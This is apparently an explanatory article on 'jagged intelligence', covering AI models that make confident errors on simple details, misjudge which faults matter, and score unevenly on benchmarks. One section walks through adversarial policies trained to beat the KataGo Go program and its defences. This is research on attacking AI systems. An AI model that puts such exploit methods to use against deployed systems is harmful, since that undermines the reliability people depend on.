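# Confident errors and pedantry over details in highly capable AI models

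## The pattern and the words used for it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can search, check and calculate in more detail than most experts. Yet they sometimes get a simple detail badly wrong, state the wrong detail with confidence, or treat a trivial fault as a serious one. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, as saying that Claude Opus 4.7 can rework a 100,000-line code base but told him to walk to a car wash 50 metres away. The model missed that the car has to get there too.

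An anecdote like this doesn't show how often models fail. Published scores show a similar contrast between strong and weak performance. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, lists the gold-medal score of Google's Gemini Deep Think at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad alongside results from ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks. The best model on ClockBench was right about half the time, compared with 90.1% for people. But that model was a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to Agarwal (2026), in *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time*. Because the two scores come from different companies' systems, they are better evidence of unevenness across the field than within any one model.

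The pattern consists of two faults, both of which direct the reader's attention to the wrong place. The first is a rare but severe error on a detail, such as a misread digit or an overlooked condition, that spoils otherwise good work. The second is giving too much weight to trivia, as when a model reviewing a manuscript objects as strongly to an inconsistent hyphen as to a wrong sample size. A model can have either fault without the other.

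### Language models and their errors

*Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a Yale Review essay by Santa Fe Institute scientist Melanie Mitchell, describes how developers train a language model. The model receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and assigns a probability to each word in its vocabulary. A separate program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to make the missing word more probable. After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", the word "deserved" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one.

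In practice the units are tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, illustrates this with a language of 17 tokens for the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid. Each tile has a token, the empty square has one, and a full stop marks a solved board. Sixteen tokens record the starting position and every later one records a move, so a model that predicts the next token is in effect choosing the next move. This basic objective does not weight tokens by their consequences, so the decimal point in a drug dose counts the same as the comma after it. Later stages of training grade whole answers and can partly correct for this.

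A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. In *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025), Karpathy calls OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, the first demonstration of the training method behind current reasoning models. The method rewards correct answers to problems that a computer can mark automatically, such as puzzles in mathematics and code. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy says models trained this way learned on their own to break a problem into intermediate calculations and to go back and forth over it. Willison's working definition of an agent is a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The tools may run code or edit files, so an agent's mistake can alter something outside the conversation.

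Researchers usually test models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions or tasks, and report accuracy, the share that the model gets right. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark. Mitchell points out that accuracy alone does not show whether a model would still do well if the same questions were slightly reworded. It also does not describe the wrong answers. An error profile does this by recording the kind, frequency, consistency, severity and stated confidence of a system's mistakes. Slips and severe errors recur in such profiles. A slip is a mistake on a detail that the model usually gets right. A severe error makes the whole result wrong or causes serious harm, even if it began with a small detail. A slip can be a severe error, though most slips are harmless.

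Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers with 90% confidence in each, about ninety are correct. A model can also express confidence without a number. An assertion with no hedge amounts to a claim of near-certainty, and most readers take it as one.

Precision and recall are two further measures for tasks that involve finding faults. Precision is the share of raised issues that are real, and recall is the share of real issues that were raised. If a manuscript contains ten real faults and a model raises eight issues, six of which are real, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. The other two issues are false positives. Neither measure accounts for severity, meaning how much a fault matters to the result or to the people who depend on it, so both would be the same even if one of the four missed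 faults invalidated the whole paper.

Pedantry means giving a minor detail more weight than the task or the field warrants. A pedantic model can be entirely accurate about the detail, as when it points out a comma that really is missing, but it overrates how much the detail matters. This is a form of severity miscalibration, which means rating a fault as more or less serious than competent experts would. The term also covers cases where a model lets a serious fault pass.

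### Four claims that need separate evidence

Talk of AI blunders tends to run together four claims that can be true or false independently of one another.

Ability is uneven across tasks. Testing this requires comparing a single model's scores on tasks that people find hard with its scores on tasks that people find easy. Relevant evidence includes results on search and calculation, compared with results on counting, copying and reading off values. It also includes the jaggedness index, a single number for how widely a model's strengths and weaknesses spread relative to people's.

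A model's answers to the same task also vary between attempts, which a single benchmark score cannot show. A model that scores 50% on ClockBench might read the same half of the clocks correctly every time, or it might read each clock correctly on half of its attempts. Only repeated runs of the same question can distinguish these cases. Researchers summarise such runs as error-incoherence, the share of a model's total error that comes from inconsistency between attempts. Repeated runs would likewise show whether the car-wash answer Karpathy got from Opus 4.7 was a slip by a model that usually mentions the car, or whether the model never mentions it and so has a standing gap in what it can do.

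Another claim is that some errors do far more harm than others. Suppose a model makes a hundred errors, of which ninety-nine do one unit of harm each and one does a thousand. That one error accounts for 91% of the total harm, so halving the error rate by removing fifty of the minor errors would make the model hardly any safer. Expert ratings of AI reviewers offer evidence on whether models can tell serious errors from minor ones, and cases in which an agent acted on a wrong detail show how the harm arises.

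Finally, a model's stated confidence may not track whether its answers are correct. Mitchell goes further, arguing that today's systems lack a sense of when they should be confident and when they should be uncertain. Calibration tests can check this claim for each model. It does not follow from uneven ability alone, since a model that read clocks badly but always said so would be uneven without misleading anyone. An error is dangerous when it is too rare for the user to expect, has serious consequences, and is stated without a hedge.

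### From Moravec's paradox to "jagged intelligence"

Long before language models, researchers observed that tasks easy for people can be hard for machines. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could reach adult level at checkers or intelligence tests with comparative ease, while the perception and mobility of a one-year-old remained difficult or impossible for them. He attributed this to evolution, arguing that perception and movement rest on a billion years of natural selection, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and seems hard only because people are not yet good at it. The newer complaint concerns more closely related tasks than the broad abilities Moravec compared, since a model may prove a theorem and then misjudge which of two decimals is larger.

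The word "jagged" seems to come from an experiment on office work. In September 2023 Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues posted *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which appeared in a journal in 2026. They studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some with access to GPT-4 and some without. About half of the consultants did up to 18 product development tasks, and those with GPT-4 finished more tasks, worked faster and earned higher grades. The other half had to decide which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, a problem the researchers and the firm had designed to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. A spreadsheet seemed to contain all the necessary information, but notes from interviews with company insiders held details that changed the answer.

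Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants got the problem right, compared with 70.6% with GPT-4 and 60% with GPT-4 plus a short introduction to prompting. The difference between the two AI groups is less than two standard errors, so the introduction itself may have done no harm. Average ratings of how coherent the recommendations were rose from 5.86 without AI to 6.90 with GPT-4 and 7.33 with GPT-4 and the introduction. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the researchers chose the problem because the model would get it wrong, so the result can't show how often current systems fail. It is still an early measured case of people using AI missing a detail more often while producing text that was rated more coherent.

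Karpathy posted the phrase "jagged intelligence" on 25 July 2024 to describe how the best models could solve complex mathematical problems and still struggle with very simple ones. His example was a model that failed to identify the larger of 9.11 and 9.9. *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence* (O'Toole, 2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the paper on the consulting experiment, replied within three minutes with a link to it, and that Karpathy answered that he might have come across the paper before. But the meaning had shifted. Karpathy's phrase describes the model by itself, whereas Dell'Acqua and colleagues counted a task as outside the frontier if people did it worse with AI than without.

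By April 2026 the term had reached the general press. The Irish Times' *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (2026) presented it as an alternative to asking whether AI is as smart as people, since AI is far better at some tasks and far worse at others. Mitchell's essay, from June of that year, is more critical. She argues that one skill often predicts ability at similar skills in people but not in AI systems, so we learn less from a model's success on a test than from a person's. She adds that the puzzling failures have persisted as the systems have progressed. However, the experiment she describes in most detail used models from 2025 or earlier, so it is weak evidence for a claim about the models of mid-2026.

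### The human yardstick

All of these uses compare models with people. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison explicit. Its baseline is the typical performance of a human population, either adults in general or experts, on each of a set of tasks. A model is jagged only to the extent that its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human one, so a model that matches the human pattern counts as smooth. The paper therefore calls jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept".

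But people are uneven too, as Morris and colleagues grant and as Karpathy says in his review of 2025. A person who can read a clock at a glance but cannot multiply two eight-digit numbers would look very jagged by the standard of a pocket calculator. Averaging over many people removes individual quirks but not the strengths and weaknesses that people share. So a "simple detail" is one that is simple for people, and a model's failure on it does not prove a deeper defect that cancels its successes.

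A related objection is that the examples are not a representative sample. Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, notes that nobody has tested Moravec's claim on a fair sample of tasks. Countless tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing tic-tac-toe, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices, but researchers find neither group interesting. If one looks only at the tasks where people and machines differ, what is hard for people will seem easy for machines, and vice versa. The forum post *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* makes the same point about what people notice, but grants that the observation is useful. Collections of AI blunders also have this weakness, because they omit the thousands of details that the same model got right.

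Much of the argument holds despite these objections. Three of the four claims above do not depend on the human pattern of abilities. Measuring variation between attempts means comparing a model with itself, measuring calibration means comparing its confidence with the right answers, and the harm from an error depends on what happens next. Experts do have to judge severity, but they judge it by the purpose of the work, and a wrong dose harms the patient regardless of who finds it easy to read. Addressing the selection problem requires tests that use a fixed set of items and count successes as well as failures.

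The claim that models' abilities are uneven does depend on comparing them with people, and that comparison has a practical use. People decide what to check by what they would expect a competent colleague to get wrong. Someone who has just watched a model rework a large code base will not think to check whether it remembered the car. A model's departure from the human pattern is therefore a fair measure of how poorly people's usual checking habits will work, even if it is a poor measure of intelligence.

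It is unclear whether the departure will last. Morris and colleagues expect it to, but they acknowledge the view that it is temporary and that a sufficiently advanced system would fix its own weaknesses. Bhatia wrote in September 2026 that models still make basic mistakes. That same month, OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Astra was substantially better at understanding what users intend. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that its successor solved extremely hard problems but had great difficulty working out what the user wanted, a fault he had thought was in the past. This is one reviewer's judgment, based partly on other users' early impressions, but if he is right, a weakness fixed in one release can return in the next.

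## Strength in detailed search and calculation

Much of models' skill on hard problems comes from doing a lot of ordinary work. A model can read a whole manuscript at once, compare a figure in the abstract with the same figure in a table ten pages later, try one approach after another, and write a short program when a calculation is too long to do in text. An expert could do any of these things, but few would check every number in a paper this way.

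Training favours the same kind of work. Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and needs so many of them that it is practical mainly where a computer can do the scoring. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* sets out Karpathy's argument that this explains much of the unevenness in models' abilities. He argues that automating a task depends on whether someone can verify the result, rather than whether they can specify the task in advance: "The more a task/job is verifiable, the more amenable it is to automation". Tests can score code automatically, but writing and business advice have no such clear score, so training improves them less.

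Karpathy also offers a simpler explanation for part of the contrast, which is that some people are describing different models. Many people who mock AI have tried only a free chatbot or its voice mode, while many who praise it use the newest paid models for programming and research. Verifiability would have to explain the remaining cases, in which a single model does well on one kind of detail and badly on another.

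### Planted errors in real preprints

In a rough test, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (*Auditing AI peer reviewers*, 2026) planted 357 errors in 30 preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and counted how many each of twelve AI reviewers found. The preprints appeared after every model's training data ended, so no model could have memorised the correct versions.

The errors are of four types. Citation errors misreport what a cited paper says, numerical errors make figures within the paper disagree, and mathematical errors corrupt an equation. "General issues" range from typos to an abstract that contradicts the body. Each type has three levels of severity:

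- A subtle numerical error changes a second decimal place, and a subtle citation error shifts a quoted value slightly or drops a qualifier.
- A clear numerical error swaps two digits, and a clear citation error might present observations as the predictions of a simulation.
- A blatant numerical error makes percentages add up to 115, and a blatant citation error reverses a finding, so that an upper limit on the energy of cosmic-ray protons becomes a lower limit.

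Each paper had a clean copy and three altered copies, and each altered copy normally contained one error of each type. Three models from different companies voted on whether a review had found each error. One of the researchers judged the reviews of a single paper without seeing the votes, and agreed with the panel on 127 of 132 decisions. In the other five, the panel counted an error as found and the researcher did not, so the published detection rates may be slightly too high.

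Six of the reviewers were single calls to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, with each model tested on two prompts. One was a one-sentence request for a referee report, and the other was a "structured" prompt with nearly a thousand lines of instructions on what to check and how. Two more reviewers used the same prompts with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which ran Opus 4.7 and could also run programs and download papers. Skepthical, the team's own system, uses computer algebra software for equations and Python code for numbers, and it always retrieves and reads cited papers. The remaining three were a reviewer from Stanford and two small open models.

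The table gives the percentage of errors that the main systems found, with astrophysics before the slash and machine learning after it.

| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 46.7 / 53.3 | 80.0 / 91.1 | 73.8 / 77.8 | 82.2 / 84.4 | 70.6 / 76.7 |
| GPT-5.5, structured | 18.2 / 57.8 | 79.5 / 91.1 | 75.6 / 91.1 | 72.7 / 84.4 | 61.3 / 81.1 |
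| Claude Code, structured | 26.7 / 60.0 | 91.1 / 86.7 | 71.4 / 71.1 | 55.6 / 75.6 | 61.0 / 73.3 |
| Opus 4.7, structured | 20.9 / 57.8 | 79.1 / 84.4 | 55.0 / 77.8 | 58.1 / 68.9 | 53.3 / 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, structured | 11.1 / 26.7 | 57.8 / 57.8 | 45.2 / 62.2 | 35.6 / 57.8 | 37.3 / 51.1 |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 22.2 / 28.9 | 80.0 / 80.0 | 73.8 / 77.8 | 66.7 / 68.9 | 60.5 / 63.9 |
| Claude Code, one sentence | 8.9 / 15.6 | 42.2 / 42.2 | 19.0 / 24.4 | 44.4 / 55.6 | 28.8 / 34.4 |

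Each field has only about 45 errors of each type, so most of these rates could easily be off by ten points or more. The Stanford reviewer found 40.7% of the astrophysics errors, and the two small models found almost none in either field.

On astrophysics, structured Claude Code found 91.1% of the numerical errors, while none of the eleven systems without enforced retrieval found more than 26.7% of the citation errors. (GPT-5.5 reached 28.9% in a side experiment with shorter instructions.) Karpathy's argument predicts this gap, since a program can check a sum more easily than a summary of someone else's findings.

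Models may also catch more numerical errors than citation errors because everything needed to catch a numerical error is in the paper, whereas a citation error may be invisible to anyone who hasn't read the cited work. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 with the same structured prompt found 57.8% of citation errors, up from 18.2%, with no change in its training. Zubeldia and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the structured single models' improvement to easier errors, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper, and the rest to the models' greater familiarity with the machine-learning literature. Skepthical, which reads the cited papers, improved much less. So access to the facts accounts for a good part of the gap, and the benchmark can't show how much verifiable training adds.

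The prompt also made a large difference to how much the model checked. With a one-sentence prompt, Claude Code read each astrophysics paper and replied without writing any multi-line scripts. With the structured prompt, it wrote and ran 21 such scripts, and its detection rate rose from 28.8% to 61.0%. Even then, it never downloaded a cited paper, although it could have.

### Blatant errors and false alarms

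More severe errors are generally easier to find. The reviewers, excluding the two small models, together found 8.7% of subtle citation errors in astrophysics and 24.3% of blatant ones. For numerical errors, the rates were 53.6% and 72.0%.

General issues don't follow the pattern. In the machine-learning papers, the reviewers found 71.1% of the subtle ones, 45.2% of the clear ones and 80.7% of the blatant ones. Subtle errors in this category include typos and repeated words, while clear ones include results that don't match the methods and claims that rely on evidence missing from the paper. The reviewers were therefore better at finding cosmetic errors than some substantive ones.

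Strong systems still miss blatant errors, mainly in citations. With the one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 caught every blatant numerical error in both fields. But structured Opus 4.7 missed three of the 15 blatant citation errors in machine learning. In astrophysics, structured Claude Code found 12 of the 45 citation errors across all severity levels, so it missed at least three of the 15 blatant ones. Structured GPT-5.5 found eight of 44, so it missed at least six blatant ones. Severity is relative to other errors of the same type, and a reversed finding may look blatant only to someone who knows the original.

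On the clean astrophysics copies, the judges considered less than 9% of the issues raised clearly false for every system except the two small models. On machine learning, the share was between 11.5% and 22.7% for the three single models with the structured prompt, and below 10% for the other larger systems. Complaints about equations were false much more often than the rest. Across the frontier systems, 30% of them were false on astrophysics and 67% on machine learning, compared with 3% of complaints about general issues.

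These figures are less reliable than the detection rates. The judges of general issues agreed with one another far less often here, and no person checked their verdicts. Skepthical's own mathematics module judged the complaints about equations, which may have biased the results in its favour. A low false-alarm rate doesn't rule out pedantry, since a pedantic remark can be correct. No human reviewers took part, so the results can't show whether the systems outperform experts.

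### Errors that invalidate a paper's claims

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, a benchmark of 713 altered papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference. To make each one, a model picked a key claim and rewrote one or more passages so that the claim no longer held. Five models from 2025 then read the altered papers, and for each paper, each model listed up to ten suspect passages, starting with the most significant.

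GPT-5 did best. It listed the planted error in 39.1% of papers but ranked it first in only 9.0%, which is less than a quarter of the papers where it found the error. Some of the passages it ranked higher may have contained real mistakes, though all the papers had passed peer review.

The scores are low partly because of how Xi and colleagues built the benchmark. The model that planted each error also judged whether the error was too easy and then searched for it, and the researchers discarded any error it found. Only about 5% of the errors that GPT-5 wrote survived the filtering and the conversion to PDF, and the researchers then kept one per paper. The 39.1% is therefore a score on the hard errors that remained, and is a poor guide to how often GPT-5 would catch an average mistake.

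The two benchmarks also plant errors differently, which may show where models are strong. Zubeldia and colleagues made each error with a single edit, so the correct value often remained elsewhere in the paper and contradicted the new one. In FLAWS, the model that inserted the errors could change several passages to keep the false version consistent. A reader then has fewer contradictions to find and must judge whether the argument holds up. Scores on FLAWS may be lower because models are better at comparing statements than at judging arguments, but the benchmarks also tested different models and selected errors differently, which could explain the gap too.

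### Mathematics by trial and correction

Recent mathematics results, including the FrontierMath score that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra, fit Karpathy's argument well. But a score doesn't show how a model reached its answers, or whether a person who could reach them would make the same mistakes elsewhere.

In *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs*, mathematics professor Vatter looks at the models' working as well as their answers. Vatter found the AI results at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad strikingly human, because the systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved the five easier problems and failed the hardest, as almost every contestant did. GPT-5 behaved very differently when Vatter gave it a problem from a first-year course.

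The task was to prove that any *n* + 1 whole numbers chosen from 1 to 2*n* + 1 include at least two with no common divisor other than 1. Attempts by GPT-5 Instant, the fast version of GPT-5, almost always began well. They used the fact that neighbouring numbers share no divisor other than 1, and sorted the numbers into the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on, with 2*n* + 1 left over. If the picks include both numbers in a pair, the proof is complete. But the *n* pairs and the leftover number make *n* + 1 groups, so each of the *n* + 1 picks might come from a different group.

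Instant often omitted the leftover number at this point. At other times it addressed the number by claiming that an odd number never shares a divisor greater than 1 with an even one, which is false because 9 and 6 share the divisor 3. The correct ending is short. If every pick comes from a different group, the picks include 2*n* + 1 and either 1 or 2, and an odd number shares no divisor greater than 1 with either. In dozens of attempts, Vatter never saw Instant produce this ending, so the failure looks persistent rather than occasional.

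Yet the same model gave a sound outline of a much more advanced proof. Vatter asked what proportion of prime numbers have the form *x*² + 3*y*², a question that takes years of coursework to answer. Instant used the right theorems in the right order and correctly concluded that half of them do. Vatter can't imagine that a person who had learned that much number theory would also make the claim about odd and even numbers.

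The reasoning version of GPT-5 usually solved the first-year problem. According to the summaries of its reasoning that Vatter saw, it first wrote the same flawed proof as Instant. It then checked the proof, found the flaw and tried to repair it. When that failed, it abandoned the approach and started again, arriving at a correct proof within a couple of minutes. Vatter calls this "pure grit" and likens it to tunnelling out of prison with a spoon. A mathematician would more likely sense how close the first attempt was and finish it.

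This suggests that long calculation with repeated checking can make up for missing insight, at least on a problem of this size. But the evidence is one mathematician's account of a few problems and a 2025 model, and it includes only a summary of the model's reasoning. It can't settle whether the much stronger models of late 2026 work the same way. Trial and correction also depends on the model catching its errors. If the reasoning version had accepted the claim about odd and even numbers, it would probably not have started again.

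### The blind spot of superhuman Go programs

Go programs are an earlier and better-measured case of strong search that relied on faulty judgment. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's groups. KataGo was the strongest publicly available program when researchers attacked it. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search guided by those estimates looks ahead from the most promising moves. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and its training goal was about as verifiable as a goal can be because the rules determine who has won.

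Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Yet the opponent lost to amateurs. It beat KataGo by luring it into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing them all, a danger that a human player would see and avoid.

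For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. One member of the team, an expert player, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program without computer help.

With more search, KataGo lost less often but still lost most games. The opponent won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million search steps per move, and 72% of another 50 when KataGo used ten million. At ten million steps, a move takes more than an hour even on high-end consumer hardware. The search follows the network's estimates, so it can use many steps on lines of play that the network has misjudged.

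KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from ring-shaped positions. The original opponent soon stopped winning against versions that used even modest search. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further against the improved program. It won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 search steps with a variation of the same strategy.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and newly trained opponents beat all of them:

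- KataGo's developers continued the training on ring-shaped positions and added new examples. A new opponent still won 56% of games against the version from May 2024, which used 65,536 search steps per move. Against a version from December 2023, another opponent won 91% of games at 512 steps with a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones.
- The researchers ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest opponent and the opponent then learned to beat KataGo. The last opponent won 42% of games against the final version at 65,536 steps. A separately trained one won 81% at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096.
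- They built a new program around a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's network design was to blame. It lost 78% of games at 65,536 steps to a retrained version of the original opponent.

Both kinds of extra training worked well against attacks that the program had already seen. The programs could learn to handle particular rings, but didn't learn the general rule that amateurs pick up easily. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the remaining cause, because a program whose only opponent shares its habits may never encounter the positions that would expose them. This limits the argument from verifiability, since a program may learn nothing about positions that never come up in training, even when an automatic check scores every game correctly.

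The win rates do not measure how often KataGo fails in ordinary use. Each attacker could consult KataGo's network during training and had a great deal of computing power to look for a weakness. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw before these attacks.

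## Mistakes on simple details

Exposing KataGo's blind spot took a specially trained opponent, but language models also fail on questions any user might type, such as how many times a letter appears in a word. A model can lose a detail while reading the question, calculating, or writing a long answer. The popular explanations cover only some of these cases.

### Letters inside tokens

In 2024, asking how many r's are in "strawberry" became the standard joke about chatbots, because many answered two instead of three. *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) reports that most models of that generation miscounted letters about half the time.

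The usual explanation for letter-counting mistakes is tokenisation. A model might receive "strawberry" as three ID numbers, which stand for the tokens "st", "raw" and "berry". The number for "berry" doesn't show that the token contains two r's, so the model has to learn each token's spelling from its training text.

But tokens don't destroy the information. Boman (2026) points out in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* that the number of r's in a word is the sum of the r's in its tokens. "Strawberry" has none in "st", one in "raw" and two in "berry". The vocabulary is finite, so a model could in principle store a count for every token and add up the counts for a word's tokens. The argument is theoretical and doesn't show that any model counts this way.

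Experiments also suggest that tokens are only part of the problem. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 39 model configurations on tasks with spelling constraints. Models did worse on longer words even when the number of tokens was the same (a correlation of −0.45 between length and success), but extra tokens made little difference among words of the same length (−0.11). The token counts came from one model family's tokeniser, so they are only approximate for the others, and the true effect of tokens may be somewhat larger.

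*See the Text* (2025) showed a small model pictures of words instead of text tokens. The model's accuracy at counting letters rose only from 58.0% to 63.8%, though reading from pictures introduces its own errors. Other small models barely seem to count. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), several open models scored close to the 33% expected from random guessing, and the Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered "1" whatever the word.

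The strawberry question is now mostly solved. GPT-5.2 still counted two r's in December 2025, when Dataconomy (2025) found that several rival assistants answered correctly. On 28 April 2026, the official ChatGPT account announced that the problem was solved "at long last". TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple … test* (2026) tried GPT-5.5, which found all three r's in "strawberry" but only two of the three in "cranberry". In June, Yank-Jacobs reported that ChatGPT still miscounted the n's in the days of the week.

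The AI vendor Opper put the strawberry question to Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and all four answered correctly. Fable 5's answer described the question as a famous test, so a correct answer is weak evidence of general counting ability. All these reports rest on one or a few answers per model, and none covers the flagship models of autumn 2026.

### Comparing and calculating numbers

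Another example from 2024 is the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this error to tokens as well. Tokenisers often split 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". The tokens' ID numbers don't encode size, and the model wrongly compares the last tokens, 11 and 9, as if they were whole numbers.

*Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) shows the working of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, when it wrongly chose 9.11 as larger than 9.8. The model compared the whole-number parts, which were equal, and then chose 9.11 because 11 is greater than 8. This would be correct for software versions, where 9.11 comes after 9.8. The model may have learned that ordering from its training text and misapplied it to decimals.

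Training can remove the error without any change to the tokens. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) reports that one small Gemma model failed on 80% of attempts before it was trained to follow instructions and 5% afterwards. The same kind of training didn't help Llama 3.1 8B, whose failure rate rose from 95% to 100%. These figures are rough at best, since the paper describes ten runs per model, which can't produce a rate of 95%. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. There seem to be no published results for 2026's flagship models, so the example can't show how current models compare decimals.

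People add long sums from right to left and carry as they go, but a model told to write only the answer starts with the leftmost digit. That digit can depend on the rightmost ones. For example, 4,999 + 5,000 is 9,999, while 4,999 + 5,001 is 10,000. The model therefore has to work out every carry internally before it writes anything.

*AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested this with random pairs of numbers between one and 100 digits long, using 100 pairs for each length. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. At 20 digits, most models already made a noticeable number of errors. The exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Most errors fell into a few recognisable types.

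*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when told to give only the number, answered 10,314 to 127 × 82 instead of 10,414. A person working on paper would add 254 and 10,160, and would get 10,314 if they forgot to carry the 1 from the tens column. The model may not have used that method, but its answer looks more like a nearly correct calculation than a guess.

Sato wanted to find the smallest problem that a model gets wrong. The "zero-error horizon" is the largest size up to which a model answers every problem of a given kind correctly. GPT-5.2's horizon for multiplication was 126, meaning it got all 15,876 products of numbers up to 126 right. Its horizon for judging whether a string of binary digits has an odd or even number of 1s was only four digits, because it answered "odd" for 11000, which has two. It also judged a string of 11 brackets to be balanced,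 which is impossible with an odd number of brackets. Even the version of GPT-5.2 that reasons before it answers often made similar bracket mistakes.

### Angles in pictures and items in lists

Models can also lose precision when they process images. A model usually cuts an image into small patches and converts each into a list of numbers, which the rest of the network processes much as it does tokens. On a clock face, the minute hand moves six degrees a minute and the hour hand only half a degree, so slightly misjudging an angle gives the wrong time. This may help explain why the best model on ClockBench read only about half of the clocks correctly. The score alone doesn't show how many of the errors came from misjudged angles rather than other mistakes, such as confusing the two hands.

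Missing items in a long list are hard to notice because an incomplete list can look as tidy as a complete one. In one task from *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), agents had to collect records from pages whose contents changed unpredictably. GPT-5 and a Claude Sonnet model returned clean rows with no duplicates but missed a third of the records. Both had perfect scores on removing duplicates and on two tasks that required retries. Claude Fable 5, a newer model, missed no records.

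Models can also miscount a list without losing any of its items. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) found that models tended to answer with even numbers. In one test, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 12 for 85% of lists with 11 items. Lists of random strings were easier for every model than the comparison lists, although the strings took up about four times as many tokens.

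Keeping a written tally can help a model count. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) prints several answers that GPT-5.2 gave, with its built-in reasoning switched off, when asked whether a list of 25 binary digits contained more 1s than 0s. In one, the model gave an incorrect count of thirteen 1s without keeping a tally. In another, it updated the count after each digit and answered correctly.

### The platinum benchmarks

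Measuring how often models fail on easy questions requires a reliable answer key, and many easy benchmarks don't have one. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow et al., 2025) therefore cleaned parts of fifteen older benchmarks that researchers had largely stopped using because models scored so well, and called the results "platinum benchmarks". The questions cover mathematics up to high-school level, logic, tables, reading, common sense and photographs.

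To find faulty questions, Vendrow and colleagues gave each one to several leading models and checked by hand every question that at least one model had apparently got wrong. They corrected wrong answers in the key and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. One word problem, for example, had ten cow stalls in its first sentence and twenty in its second. The questions about photographs all needed new answers, and only 248 of the 600 were kept.

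Cleaning the benchmarks removed many apparent errors, but the effect varied widely. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the average number of errors per model fell from 10.1 to 5.2, so about half were due to flaws in the benchmark. Bad questions accounted for 77% of the errors on SVAMP, another set of word problems, but only 5% on high-school mathematics and 10% on the Winograd test, which tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to.

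Nearly every model still made mistakes on nearly every benchmark, apart from the simplest arithmetic. OpenAI's o1, at its highest reasoning setting, did best on the text questions, with 13 errors in 2,752, or about one in 200. Five of the 13 were on the Winograd test. In one Winograd question, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Asked what "it" was, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 all chose the pen instead of the coffee. On the 248 questions about photographs, the best models made six errors and the worst made 29.

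Some of the remaining errors followed a pattern, which Vendrow and colleagues confirmed by generating similar questions. When asked which of two events happened second, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral Small named the first event more than 85% of the time. In one case, Gemini 1.5 Pro worked out the order correctly but then answered with the wrong event.

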